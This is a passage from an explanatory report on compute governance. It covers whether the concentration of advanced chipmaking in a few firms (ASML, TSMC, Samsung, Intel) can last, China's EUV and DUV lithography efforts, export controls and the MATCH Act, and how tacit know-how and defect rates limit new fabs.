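# Whether control of chip fabrication can survive advanced and distributed manufacturing

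## Why AI oversight leans on a few chipmakers

Compute governance means that governments, or some future treaty body, oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, counting or restricting the chips used to train and run AI models. The United States already does some of this. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it also restricts exports of the machines that make them. Other proposals go further, calling for a worldwide register of AI chips or a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard version of the case for compute governance. Like most of this literature, it relies on the fact that very few companies can currently make advanced AI chips, and only one sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Steps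 that so few companies can perform are chokepoints, because whoever controls those companies controls the supply of chips.

This concentration may not last. A rival state could build its own chip industry. AI systems might help engineers learn chipmaking much faster, or factories might become small and cheap. More speculative proposals describe factories that copy themselves and machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. How much these changes would matter depends on what the concentration consists of and which controls would fail without it.

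### From sand to AI chip

An AI chip is a processor that does the calculations for training and using AI. It is usually a large piece of silicon packaged with fast memory. To make one, refiners extract very pure silicon from sand, and wafer makers grow it into a crystal and slice the crystal into thin, polished discs called wafers. A chip factory, or fab, then builds circuits on each wafer layer by layer.

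*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) lists deposition, resist, lithography, etching, ionization and packaging, and a wafer passes through most of them many times. Deposition coats the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor. A light-sensitive layer, the resist, goes on top. Lithography then prints the circuit pattern. According to Nikon's *Fabricating high-precision, multifunctional semiconductors*, lenses shrink a pattern drawn on a glass plate and project it onto the wafer in a cleanroom, because a speck of dust on the lens or the wafer can spoil the circuit. Etching removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Ionization shoots impurity atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. According to PCIM's *Introduction to semiconductor manufacturing*, a heat treatment then repairs the damage to the crystal, and metal wiring connects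 the transistors.

Each generation of this technology, or process node, has a name such as "7 nm". A smaller number means denser transistors but no longer corresponds to a physical length. Making a 7 nm chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to MKS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, and each must be nearly perfect because a single serious defect can ruin the chip. A fab that can make a chip can therefore make it in quantity only if its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is high enough.

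Lithography has the narrowest supply. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and print the finest patterns in fewer steps. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. *ASML's Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*, an item from Rallies, an investors' news feed, puts ASML's share of all lithography at roughly 90%, though this is only a rough indication. In 2025 ASML sold 300 new and 27 used lithography systems of every kind (ASML, 2026), few enough to track individually. ASML also depends on a single supplier, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, for all its optics, according to a commentary on its annual report at longform.social. Etching is less concentrated, and the investment newsletter telltales names three relevant companies, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron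 and Lam Research.

Most companies that design AI chips hire a foundry, or contract manufacturer, to make them. Nvidia, for example, owns no fabs, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The largest foundry by far is TSMC of Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of world foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share at 73% for the first quarter. That share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

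These percentages cover every kind of chip that foundries sell, including display drivers. For AI chips, better evidence is TrendForce's report that orders for AI processors kept TSMC's 3 nm and 5/4 nm lines fully booked. TSMC gets most of the orders, but at least two other companies can also make the most advanced chips. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). An overseer therefore has to watch all three companies.

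Once a wafer is finished, electrical tests identify the working chips, and packaging joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it. The main makers of this memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, all ASML customers, as Heise's *Lithography systems* notes. So even a country with its own good processor line would need a second advanced industry, for memory, to make AI chips.

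Nvidia dominates chip design. Sastry and colleagues gave it over 90% of the market for data-centre processors, but their sources date from 2021 to 2023, so the figure is out of date. Nvidia's share also matters less to oversight than it seems to, because a new designer still has to find a fab. Google and other firms already design their own AI processors, and Nvidia could lose half its market without increasing the number of factories an overseer has to monitor.

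### What the small number of makers makes possible

Sastry and colleagues compare the data, algorithms and computing power needed to build an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published. Computing power requires chips, which are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues claim that chips have four advantages as a target of regulation.

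AI chips are detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of them in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. The chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and a chip can't run two users' calculations at the same time. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations per second each performs. Finally, only a few companies make them, which is a fact about the industry rather than the hardware. Sastry and colleagues say this concentration strengthens the other three properties, but concede that it "could change over time".

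*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how ready they are for use. They can also be divided fairly cleanly by whether they would still work if chipmaking were no longer concentrated in a few companies.

Export controls work only if buyers cannot get the chips elsewhere, so they depend on there being few chipmakers. Ansari calls their efficacy "structurally dependent on manufacturing concentration". A register of chips also depends on having few makers, because the practical way to fill one is to record each chip as it leaves the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips finer than 14 nm, few enough for inspectors to cover. Proposals to build meters, location checks or off-switches into the chips have the same dependence, because every manufacturer must be required to include them. If even one good manufacturer were outside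 the rule, buyers could go there instead.

Other controls apply where the chips end up, so they don't depend on how many fabs exist. Inspectors can visit a data centre regardless of who made its hardware. Utilities already meter its electricity, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared site, though Ansari warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and refuse some of them.

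Inspection, however, shows only what is in the buildings that inspectors know about. To conclude that no large stock of chips sits somewhere else, they need to compare what they find with a total from production counts. Without that total, they can still check declared sites but cannot show that these are the only sites. When chipmakers multiply, export controls fail outright, while inspection still works but provides less and less assurance.

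### Three ways the concentration could end

If a rival state built a complete second supply chain, with its own lithography machines, fabs and memory plants, export controls would lose their force against that state and any country it chose to supply. Counting chips would still be possible in principle. The new fabs would be few, enormous and hard to hide, and Ansari cites work that rates the monitoring of new fab construction as technologically ready today. But counting the chips that leave those fabs would require their government's consent, so the exporting countries would have to negotiate what they could previously impose.

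China is the obvious candidate, and much depends on its effort to build its own lithography machines. China's three largest foundries together held 8.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. This low and falling share is weak evidence that China is far from succeeding. A government that wants AI chips for security reasons may run its best production lines at a loss, and a small output would hardly show in revenue shares while AI demand is raising TSMC's share. Export controls can also backfire, as in a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, reported by Ansari, in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation.

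Oversight could also fail without a great power's involvement. If hundreds of small producers could each make useful AI chips, an overseer might easily find any one of them but would still lose track of the total number of chips. Counting chips as they leave the factory is practical with two dozen factories, but with two thousand it becomes ordinary business regulation, with the usual gaps. A rule that every chip must carry a meter would have the same problem. Supply-side control, which limits who can make something by restricting the necessary equipment, materials or know-how, might still work. If all the small producers had to buy the same tool from the same vendor, the chokepoint would move one step up the supply chain, and an overseer could apply controls there.

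Production could also become too small to notice. Modern fabs are easy to detect because of their size, construction sites and electricity use, and most verification plans assume this. If AI chips could be made in an ordinary-looking room, inspectors would have the legal right to enter but would not know where to go. Even one such maker would be a problem. Controls on data centres might still work if the chips had to work together in large numbers and used a lot of power. Those controls would weaken too if the new method also produced tiny computers that needed little power.

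It is not obvious which threat is most serious, because a second national supply chain would reduce visibility the least but is by far the closest to happening.

### How durable do recent authors think it is?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development later. The regime he has in mind would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips so that they go only to those data centres. He thinks failure to track new production is one way governments could lose this option, and that it would be difficult to reverse. But he is not very worried about it, because he thinks a manufacturing method that doesn't need giant fabs is unlikely in the near term. Chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes, and new semiconductor processes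 have historically taken decades to mature. He also expects tracking new production to be "considerably easier" than finding chips that companies have already sold. He recommends keeping the supply chain narrow and, at a minimum, allowing chipmaking equipment to go only to countries likely to accept verification later.

The historical argument is reasonable, but it is based on how fast human engineers have worked. Barnett worries in the same paper that AI systems could automate AI research and so defeat any restriction on researchers, yet he does not ask whether similar systems could shorten the decades that a new manufacturing process needs. Perhaps they could not, since much of the time in a fab goes into running wafers and waiting for results. The question is still open, and his confidence about the near term depends on the answer.

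Ansari is more worried, and calls the concentration a "structural contingency" on which the entire architecture of hardware governance rests. On-chip meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If work started in 2026, they would reach that point in the early to middle 2030s. If manufacturing has dispersed by then, nobody will have the leverage to make chipmakers install them. Ansari says that the window is narrowing but does not estimate when manufacturing will disperse. The description of who dominates fabrication is as of 2023, and TSMC's share of foundry revenue has grown since 2024. Market data do not yet show the narrowing, so it must be a forecast about capability, mostly Chinese capability.

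*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists both the viability of compute governance and the time a country would need to produce AI chips domestically as open research questions. Even a permanent chokepoint would not be enough to keep compute governance viable. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, and if that continued, an ordinary consumer graphics card would eventually be enough.

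### Four questions for any new way of making chips

The relevant proposals and precedents range from those already under way to those that exist only as designs, and they tend to attract enthusiasm before their details are worked out. Asking the same four questions about each makes them easier to compare.

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make the best chips today. A laboratory demonstration or a published design does not change that unless other people can repeat the result without the unwritten know-how of the team that first achieved it.

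Many apparent threats to control of chip fabrication are less serious than they seem because the quality or volume of their output is too low. One current EUV machine can process 230 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, and frontier training uses chips by the tens of thousands. A device that makes one working transistor, or one working chip a week, does not weaken the chokepoint.

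New chipmaking methods usually remove one bottleneck and keep another, and whichever input stays scarce is the natural place for the next control. Scarce inputs now include EUV machines, the optics inside them, high-bandwidth memory and experienced process engineers. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, has 5,100 suppliers, so a newcomer that does without its machines must also replace or do without much of that network.

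Another question is what an overseer can still see. Today an overseer can see fab construction, power consumption, equipment sales and customs records, and then the data centres themselves. A method that scores badly on the other three questions can still be dangerous if a patient state or company could use it for years before anyone found out.

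## China's effort to build its own lithography machines

China is trying to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML can now sell. Its engineers have produced EUV light, but there are no reports yet of a working chip made with it. Chinese fabs make fairly advanced chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, most of them from ASML. News reports sometimes confuse the two technologies, but only a Chinese EUV machine would end ASML's monopoly, since Chinese fabs already own DUV machines and a domestic one would add to their supply.

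### How an EUV machine works

To make EUV light, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum at 70 metres per second, according to ASML. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, and the machine repeats the process 50,000 times a second to produce enough of it. The droplets are about 20 micrometres across, according to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, and the main laser has an average power of roughly 20 kilowatts, of which about 5% ends up as usable EUV light.

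Flattening the droplet did a lot to make the technology practical. The laser beam is wider than a droplet, so most of a single shot would miss. Engineers at ASML and its light-source subsidiary Cymer spread the tin into a disc about 400 micrometres wide and so converted more than 4% of the laser's energy into EUV light, according to Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017).

A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the machine. The collector sits close to exploding tin, and *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020) notes that wherever a tin deposit just a few nanometres thick forms, the mirror reflects almost no EUV light. ASML protects the collector with a flow of gas that turns stray tin into compounds and carries them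 away. Its collectors now typically last well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. A fab, unlike a laboratory, could not tolerate a collector that fails after a few days.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the whole light path has to be in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are coated with many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each nanometres thick. Each mirror reflects only about 68–70% of the light, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026). Less than 3% would be left after ten such reflections, so the source has to be very powerful. Laser Focus World reports that a machine processing 100 wafers an hour needs more than 200 watts at the intermediate focus to deliver a little over half a watt to the wafer. The mirrors take months to produce, according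 to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

Finally, one stage moves the wafer under the beam while another moves the mask, the plate that carries the pattern. Each new layer has to line up with the one below, and engineers call the alignment error overlay. Under Dutch export rules, the best DUV machines have an overlay of 1.5 nm or less. An EUV machine prints finer patterns, so it probably needs at least similar accuracy.

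Most Chinese announcements concern the light source. A weak source slows the machine, because each patch of the wafer needs a certain dose of light, but it does not blur the pattern. Poor mirrors blur the pattern, and poor stages misalign it. A government willing to pay could make up for slow machines by building more of them, but this would not help if none of them printed accurately enough.

### Export controls and the DUV detour

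The Chinese foundry SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, according to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked the delivery in 2019 under heavy American pressure. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

Chinese chipmakers turned instead to immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. The machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, about fourteen times that of EUV. To make features finer than one exposure allows, a fab exposes the same layer several times with different patterns, a method called multiple patterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

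Controls on these DUV machines came later and in stages. *Challenges to Chokepoints* is the best account of them. It is by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute who interviewed American and Dutch ex-officials. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the most accurate models in June 2023. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to models with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm, if the buyer meant to make advanced chips, and the Dutch matched this in September 2024. Chinese buyers used the interval to import more machines. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 more in November, under Dutch licences that allowed deliveries until January 2024. By one estimate, in the Hindustan Times article *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as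 many as at the end of 2023.

In *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin argue that SMIC made China's much-publicised 7 nm chips with this stockpile of ASML machines, bought before the restrictions took effect. They conclude that the chips were not evidence of Chinese progress in lithography. SMIC has since used DUV machines again for a more advanced process, N+3, on which it made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, according to a teardown in TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026).

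TechInsights nevertheless concluded that N+3 would not be viable for making data-centre AI chips. These chips are much larger than phone chips, so each one is more likely to be spoiled by a defect, and TechInsights expected low yields from a new process that relies on DUV. It added that China might keep developing the process out of national pride.

China's SMIC uses DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Hindustan Times, which does not say whether the process is N+3. Industry insiders put the yield of this approach at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Each wafer therefore produces about half as many usable chips, and it also takes longer to process. An ordinary company would struggle to sell chips made this way, but a government that cannot buy better chips abroad may accept the cost. The technical limit may be harder to get around. David Dai of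 the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

The number of AI chips China makes depends on these yields, but also on how many wafers SMIC sets aside for AI chips and how much high-bandwidth memory is available to package with the processors. The evidence on memory is indirect. The industry expects new Chinese supply to bring down the soaring price of memory, but this concerns older kinds of memory chip, which DUV machines can make without much trouble. The forecast therefore doesn't show that China has enough of the stacked memory that AI chips use.

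### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced systems are about the size of a school bus. The prototype was generating EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

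Most of this account comes from two anonymous sources, so some caution is needed. But it is detailed, and the official response did little to undermine it. A commentary in the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, attacked the report but, as Asia Times points out, did not deny that the laboratory exists.

The project depends heavily on ASML's past work. Its team includes former ASML engineers, some recently retired, who work under false names. The sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Parts come from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. The prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. Salvaged parts may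 be enough for one prototype, but China could not equip several fabs with them. It would have to make the parts itself, and Techzine rightly identifies copying ASML's supplier network as the fundamental hurdle.

According to Reuters' sources, the prototype lags behind mainly because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like those that Zeiss supplies to ASML. An institute in Changchun made the prototype operational by bringing EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

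ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and delivered its first EUV machine in 2010, and the first commercial chips followed in 2019. Techzine places China somewhere between the first two of these steps and expects it to move faster than ASML did, because China knows that the technology works and has people who have built it before. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Korean specialists doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Their view may be compatible with the 2030 date, because a prototype that prints one working chip in 2030 could still be years away from processing thousands of wafers reliably.

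### Chinese DUV machines and a 15-watt light source

In July 2026 a source told Reuters that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from earlier Chinese lithography firms. It reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. These machines do not use EUV light, so they do not address the Shenzhen prototype's central problem.

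Twenty-five machines would add about 7% to the 340 or more that Chinese fabs already have. The source said that Aishengna's model needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that making a handful of such tools is different from making tools that work accurately over thousands of wafer runs. Even so, the machines could matter if Western governments banned all further sales and servicing, because Chinese fabs would still have a domestic supplier, though a poor one, of the equipment that now makes their best chips.

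The most publicised EUV claim since the Shenzhen report came in October 2026 from Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory. It exhibited a light source in Shanghai, without switching it on, and claimed an output of more than 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% domestic components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* stresses that these claims all come from the company, which has not explained whether the 90% refers to the number of parts, their value or something else.

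Langdao has not disclosed where it measured the 15 watts, so the figure may not be comparable with ASML's, which gives the power at the intermediate focus, after the collector has gathered the light. According to Tom's Hardware, Langdao's figure is probably for the plasma itself, since the company has not shown a complete system for collecting the light. The difference could be large, because plasma emits light in every direction and the collectors that Laser Focus World describes cover a little over 5 of the 12.6 steradians in a full sphere. If the 15 watts were the total in all directions, such a collector would catch about 6 watts and lose some of that in reflection.

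ASML has meanwhile moved beyond its 250-watt sources. Its current ones reach 600 watts, according to TrendForce (2026), and in February 2026 it demonstrated 1,000 watts, though only as a proof of concept (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). The 1,000 watts is the power of the light source, not of the laser that drives it, according to heise's *EUV Lithography*.

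| Light source | EUV power | Where measured | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymer, in early ASML machines, 2012 | up to 11 W | Intermediate focus | Early systems | Tom's Hardware |
| ASML, 2018–2019 | 250 W | Intermediate focus | Commercial production | Tom's Hardware |
| ASML, 2026 | 600 W | At the light source | Commercial production | TrendForce |
| ASML, 2026 | 1,000 W | At the light source | Proof of concept | heise |
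| Harbin Institute of Technology, 2025 | about 100 W | Not stated | Research, according to Chinese media | Asia Times |
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | over 15 W | Undisclosed, probably at the plasma | Company claim | Tom's Hardware |

On paper, Langdao is roughly where Cymer was in 2012, perhaps further back. Cymer and ASML took about six years to get from 11 watts to 125–150 watts. The Harbin source looks stronger, but it forms its plasma partly with an electric discharge, which some analysts think is difficult to scale up. This method is more common in mask-inspection equipment.

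Several other Chinese teams are working on the light source. One led by Lin Nan, formerly of ASML, reported converting 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, against a commercial standard of 5.5%, according to Asia Times. It uses solid-state lasers, an area where Chinese industry is already strong, instead of ASML's carbon dioxide lasers. EUVIC Optics, a start-up that also chose solid-state lasers, raised about $7 million in November 2026, and its head says its prototype is already good enough for finding defects in chips and developing resists, according to the Russian-language report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Such products could pay for further work, but they are not lithography machines. Having so many teams makes it more likely that one will eventually build a strong source, but it does much less to advance the mirrors and stages.

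CSIS warns that Chinese companies and local governments have good reasons to exaggerate, since a reported breakthrough brings funding and political recognition. That warning applies much more to Langdao than to the Shenzhen project, which its leaders tried to keep secret.

### Did the controls delay a rival or create one?

The dispute over export controls now centres on the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the United States Congress in April 2026. It would give allied governments 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to adopt restrictions like the American ones. If they did not, and if further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment itself (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).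 The restrictions would cover many more DUV machines, as well as repairs and software updates for machines already at designated Chinese sites.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its sponsors wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, and Congress would probably decide within weeks, according to Hindustan Times. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and the European Commission also wants it scrapped.

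Supporters of controls can cite three people inside the Chinese effort, who told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. They can also argue that the DUV stockpile was a result of late controls. Several of the American ex-officials Dylan interviewed wished they had acted faster. According to IO+, Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out whatever the West does.

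Opponents of export controls reply that the controls give China a reason to build its own machines. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said in 2023 that they were forcing the Chinese to become very innovative. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest here, since China provided 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but Bernstein's figures also fit the argument. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead.

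That rise in market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers every kind of chipmaking tool, and CSIS describes lithography as the field where Chinese firms have advanced least. CSIS also notes that Beijing made lithography a priority before the American controls began, so the controls did not create the ambition, though they may well have increased the effort. China started its recruitment drive for foreign-based chip experts in 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked the EUV sale, and the programme behind the Shenzhen prototype began around the same time.

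For EUV, it seems likely that the controls both delayed China and sped up its effort to build its own machines, and that the delay has so far mattered more. Without the ban, SMIC could have had EUV machines from about 2019. Six years later, when Reuters described the prototype, China still had no working EUV chip. Even if the ban leads to a Chinese machine several years sooner, Chinese fabs will have gone a long time without the equipment their competitors use.

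The case for the MATCH Act is less clear, because the DUV machines are already in China. Chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers to keep production running, so ending servicing would probably hurt output at first. But a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in Hindustan Times expects that the machines would then pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. If so, the bill would reduce Chinese chip production now but strengthen a Chinese toolmaker later. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the next few years matter, which can't be settled by evidence about lithography.

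### If China succeeds

A Chinese EUV machine would still leave chipmaking in the hands of a few producers. Judging by the present effort, China's supply chain would be at least as narrow as the Western one. A single state-run project is developing the EUV machine, Huawei coordinates most of the companies, a few institutes make the optics, and SMIC is the main foundry. The machines would probably be large, and slow at first, so China would need many of them, which would help any inspectors Beijing agreed to admit.

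Export controls, however, would no longer work against China or its customers. Even the present controls require more cooperation than they seem to, because ASML is Dutch. The United States can put pressure on the company mainly because its machines contain American technology, including a light source from San Diego. The United States would have no such leverage over machines made entirely in China.

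Secrecy would make an agreement harder to verify. The Shenzhen prototype was complete for most of a year before the public learned of it, even though the wider effort involved thousands of engineers. Outward signs included patents on EUV light sources, an optics institute advertising "uncapped" salaries and auctions of old ASML equipment. These suggest that China is working on EUV, but an inspector could not use them to count China's machines. An agreement would therefore have to cover the workshops that build lithography machines and the makers of their mirrors, as well as the fabs.

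An agreement would also be easier to reach before China succeeds than after. The United States and the Netherlands could now offer Beijing chips or EUV machines in return for inspections, but that offer will lose most of its value once China can make its own.

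## Learning to make chips that work, and how far AI can speed it up

Making good chips takes experience as well as the right machines. The Shenzhen project needed both ASML parts and former ASML engineers, and a fab depends on similar experience at each of its thousand or so steps. If AI systems could do most of the learning, anyone who got the machines could soon use them well. Otherwise, the need for experience would remain a barrier even after ASML lost its monopoly.

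### Know-how that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people can do but cannot fully explain. A cyclist stays upright without being able to state the rule she follows, and reading the rule would not teach anyone else to ride.

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing among physicists copying the TEA laser, a new kind of laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It was small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later of the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The successful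 ones had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or exchanged staff with it, and many had to go back for more help after a first attempt failed. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it did not work and they could not explain why.

Part of the trouble was that the laser's own builders did not know which of its features mattered. One laser worked only because of a property of its transformer that its makers thought insignificant. The precise curve specified for the electrodes, however, was unnecessary. One laboratory found it impossible to machine, but another filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Some physicists also withheld information by answering a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, so the visitor had to know what to ask.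 Know-how that looks tacit from outside can therefore include ordinary secrets and unnoticed facts as well as skill.

Some people doubt that personal contact matters so much. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial about Western laboratories that for years could not reproduce Russian measurements of sapphire, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Collins himself allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. A strong team can sometimes rediscover what it can't learn from others, and AI might make more teams capable of this.

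### How chipmakers copy their own factories

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery write in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (1996) that many chipmaking steps rest on "art and know-how rather than science" and are hard to repeat on other equipment or in another building. Chip companies face this difficulty even with their own processes, which they usually develop in one fab and then move to others for mass production.

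Intel began to have trouble moving processes between fabs when chip features were about one micrometre wide. According to McDonald's *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method*, most projects checked only that the finished devices matched, and engineers at the receiving fab kept making changes as long as they did. Gasser (1998) reports in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* that these uncontrolled improvements could limit output. Intel's remedy, which it named Copy Exactly, was to copy everything, including process flows and equipment (Intel, 1998). A plant manager quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level* said that a difference in humidity could change yields substantially, and that Intel spent weeks matching the air in an Arizona fab to the air in the Oregon one.

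The evidence that Copy Exactly works comes from Intel's own staff. But Intel's decision to adopt it suggests that its engineers didn't know which details mattered, because if they had, they would have copied only those. A newcomer has no working fab to copy, so it can't use the method.

TSMC did have working fabs to copy when it built in Arizona, and it still had to move people. From April 2021 it brought hundreds of American recruits to its plant in Tainan for 12 to 18 months of training, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). This was not enough. Fortune (2023) reported that the company could not find enough skilled workers and would delay mass production to 2025, and TSMC planned to send over more Taiwanese staff, according to 3DTested's *TSMC to Send More Taiwanese Workers to U.S.*

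In October 2024, however, the head of TSMC's American business said the Arizona fab's yield was 4% better than that of comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. That is a company's claim about itself, but if it is roughly right, the know-how can leave Taiwan. The move took about three and a half years from when the first recruits arrived in Tainan, though part of that time went into construction. TSMC also had the original fabs, the written procedures and willing teachers, all of which a rival would lack.

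The training continued because each new process node requires new know-how. Sohail reports in *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* that Arizona's engineers are travelling to Taiwan again to learn 3 nm and 2 nm production.

### Why small error rates ruin large chips

A fab can master nearly all of its process and still produce very few working chips, because errors accumulate. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each one succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of chips survive them all (0.999^1,000). At 99.99% per step, about 90% survive. At 99%, only about four in 100,000 do.

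Engineers more often estimate yield from the number of defects on the wafer. The simplest formula is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres, D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718. If defects land at random, a chip of area A receives A × D of them on average, and the formula gives the probability that it receives none. A large chip suffers much more than a small one from the same dirty process.

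| Chip | Area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1 cm² | 90% | 61% |
| AI chip | 8 cm² | 45% | 2% |

A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 700 cm², enough for at most 88 of these AI chips. About 40 would work in the cleaner fab, but only one or two in the dirtier one. The phone chipmaker would lose a third of its output by moving to the dirtier fab, a serious loss but one it could survive. The same effect explains TechInsights' doubts about making AI chips with SMIC's N+3 process.

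The formula underestimates yields for large chips, though, because real defects come in clusters. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) cites work suggesting that the variance in the number of defects can be ten times what random scatter would produce. When several defects land on the same chip, they ruin only that chip. Designers also put spare circuits on large chips so that some chips with a faulty block can still be sold. A newcomer with 0.5 defects per cm² might therefore achieve a yield above 2%, but it would still need many times more wafers than an established fab to make the same number of AI chips.

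### How fabs learn

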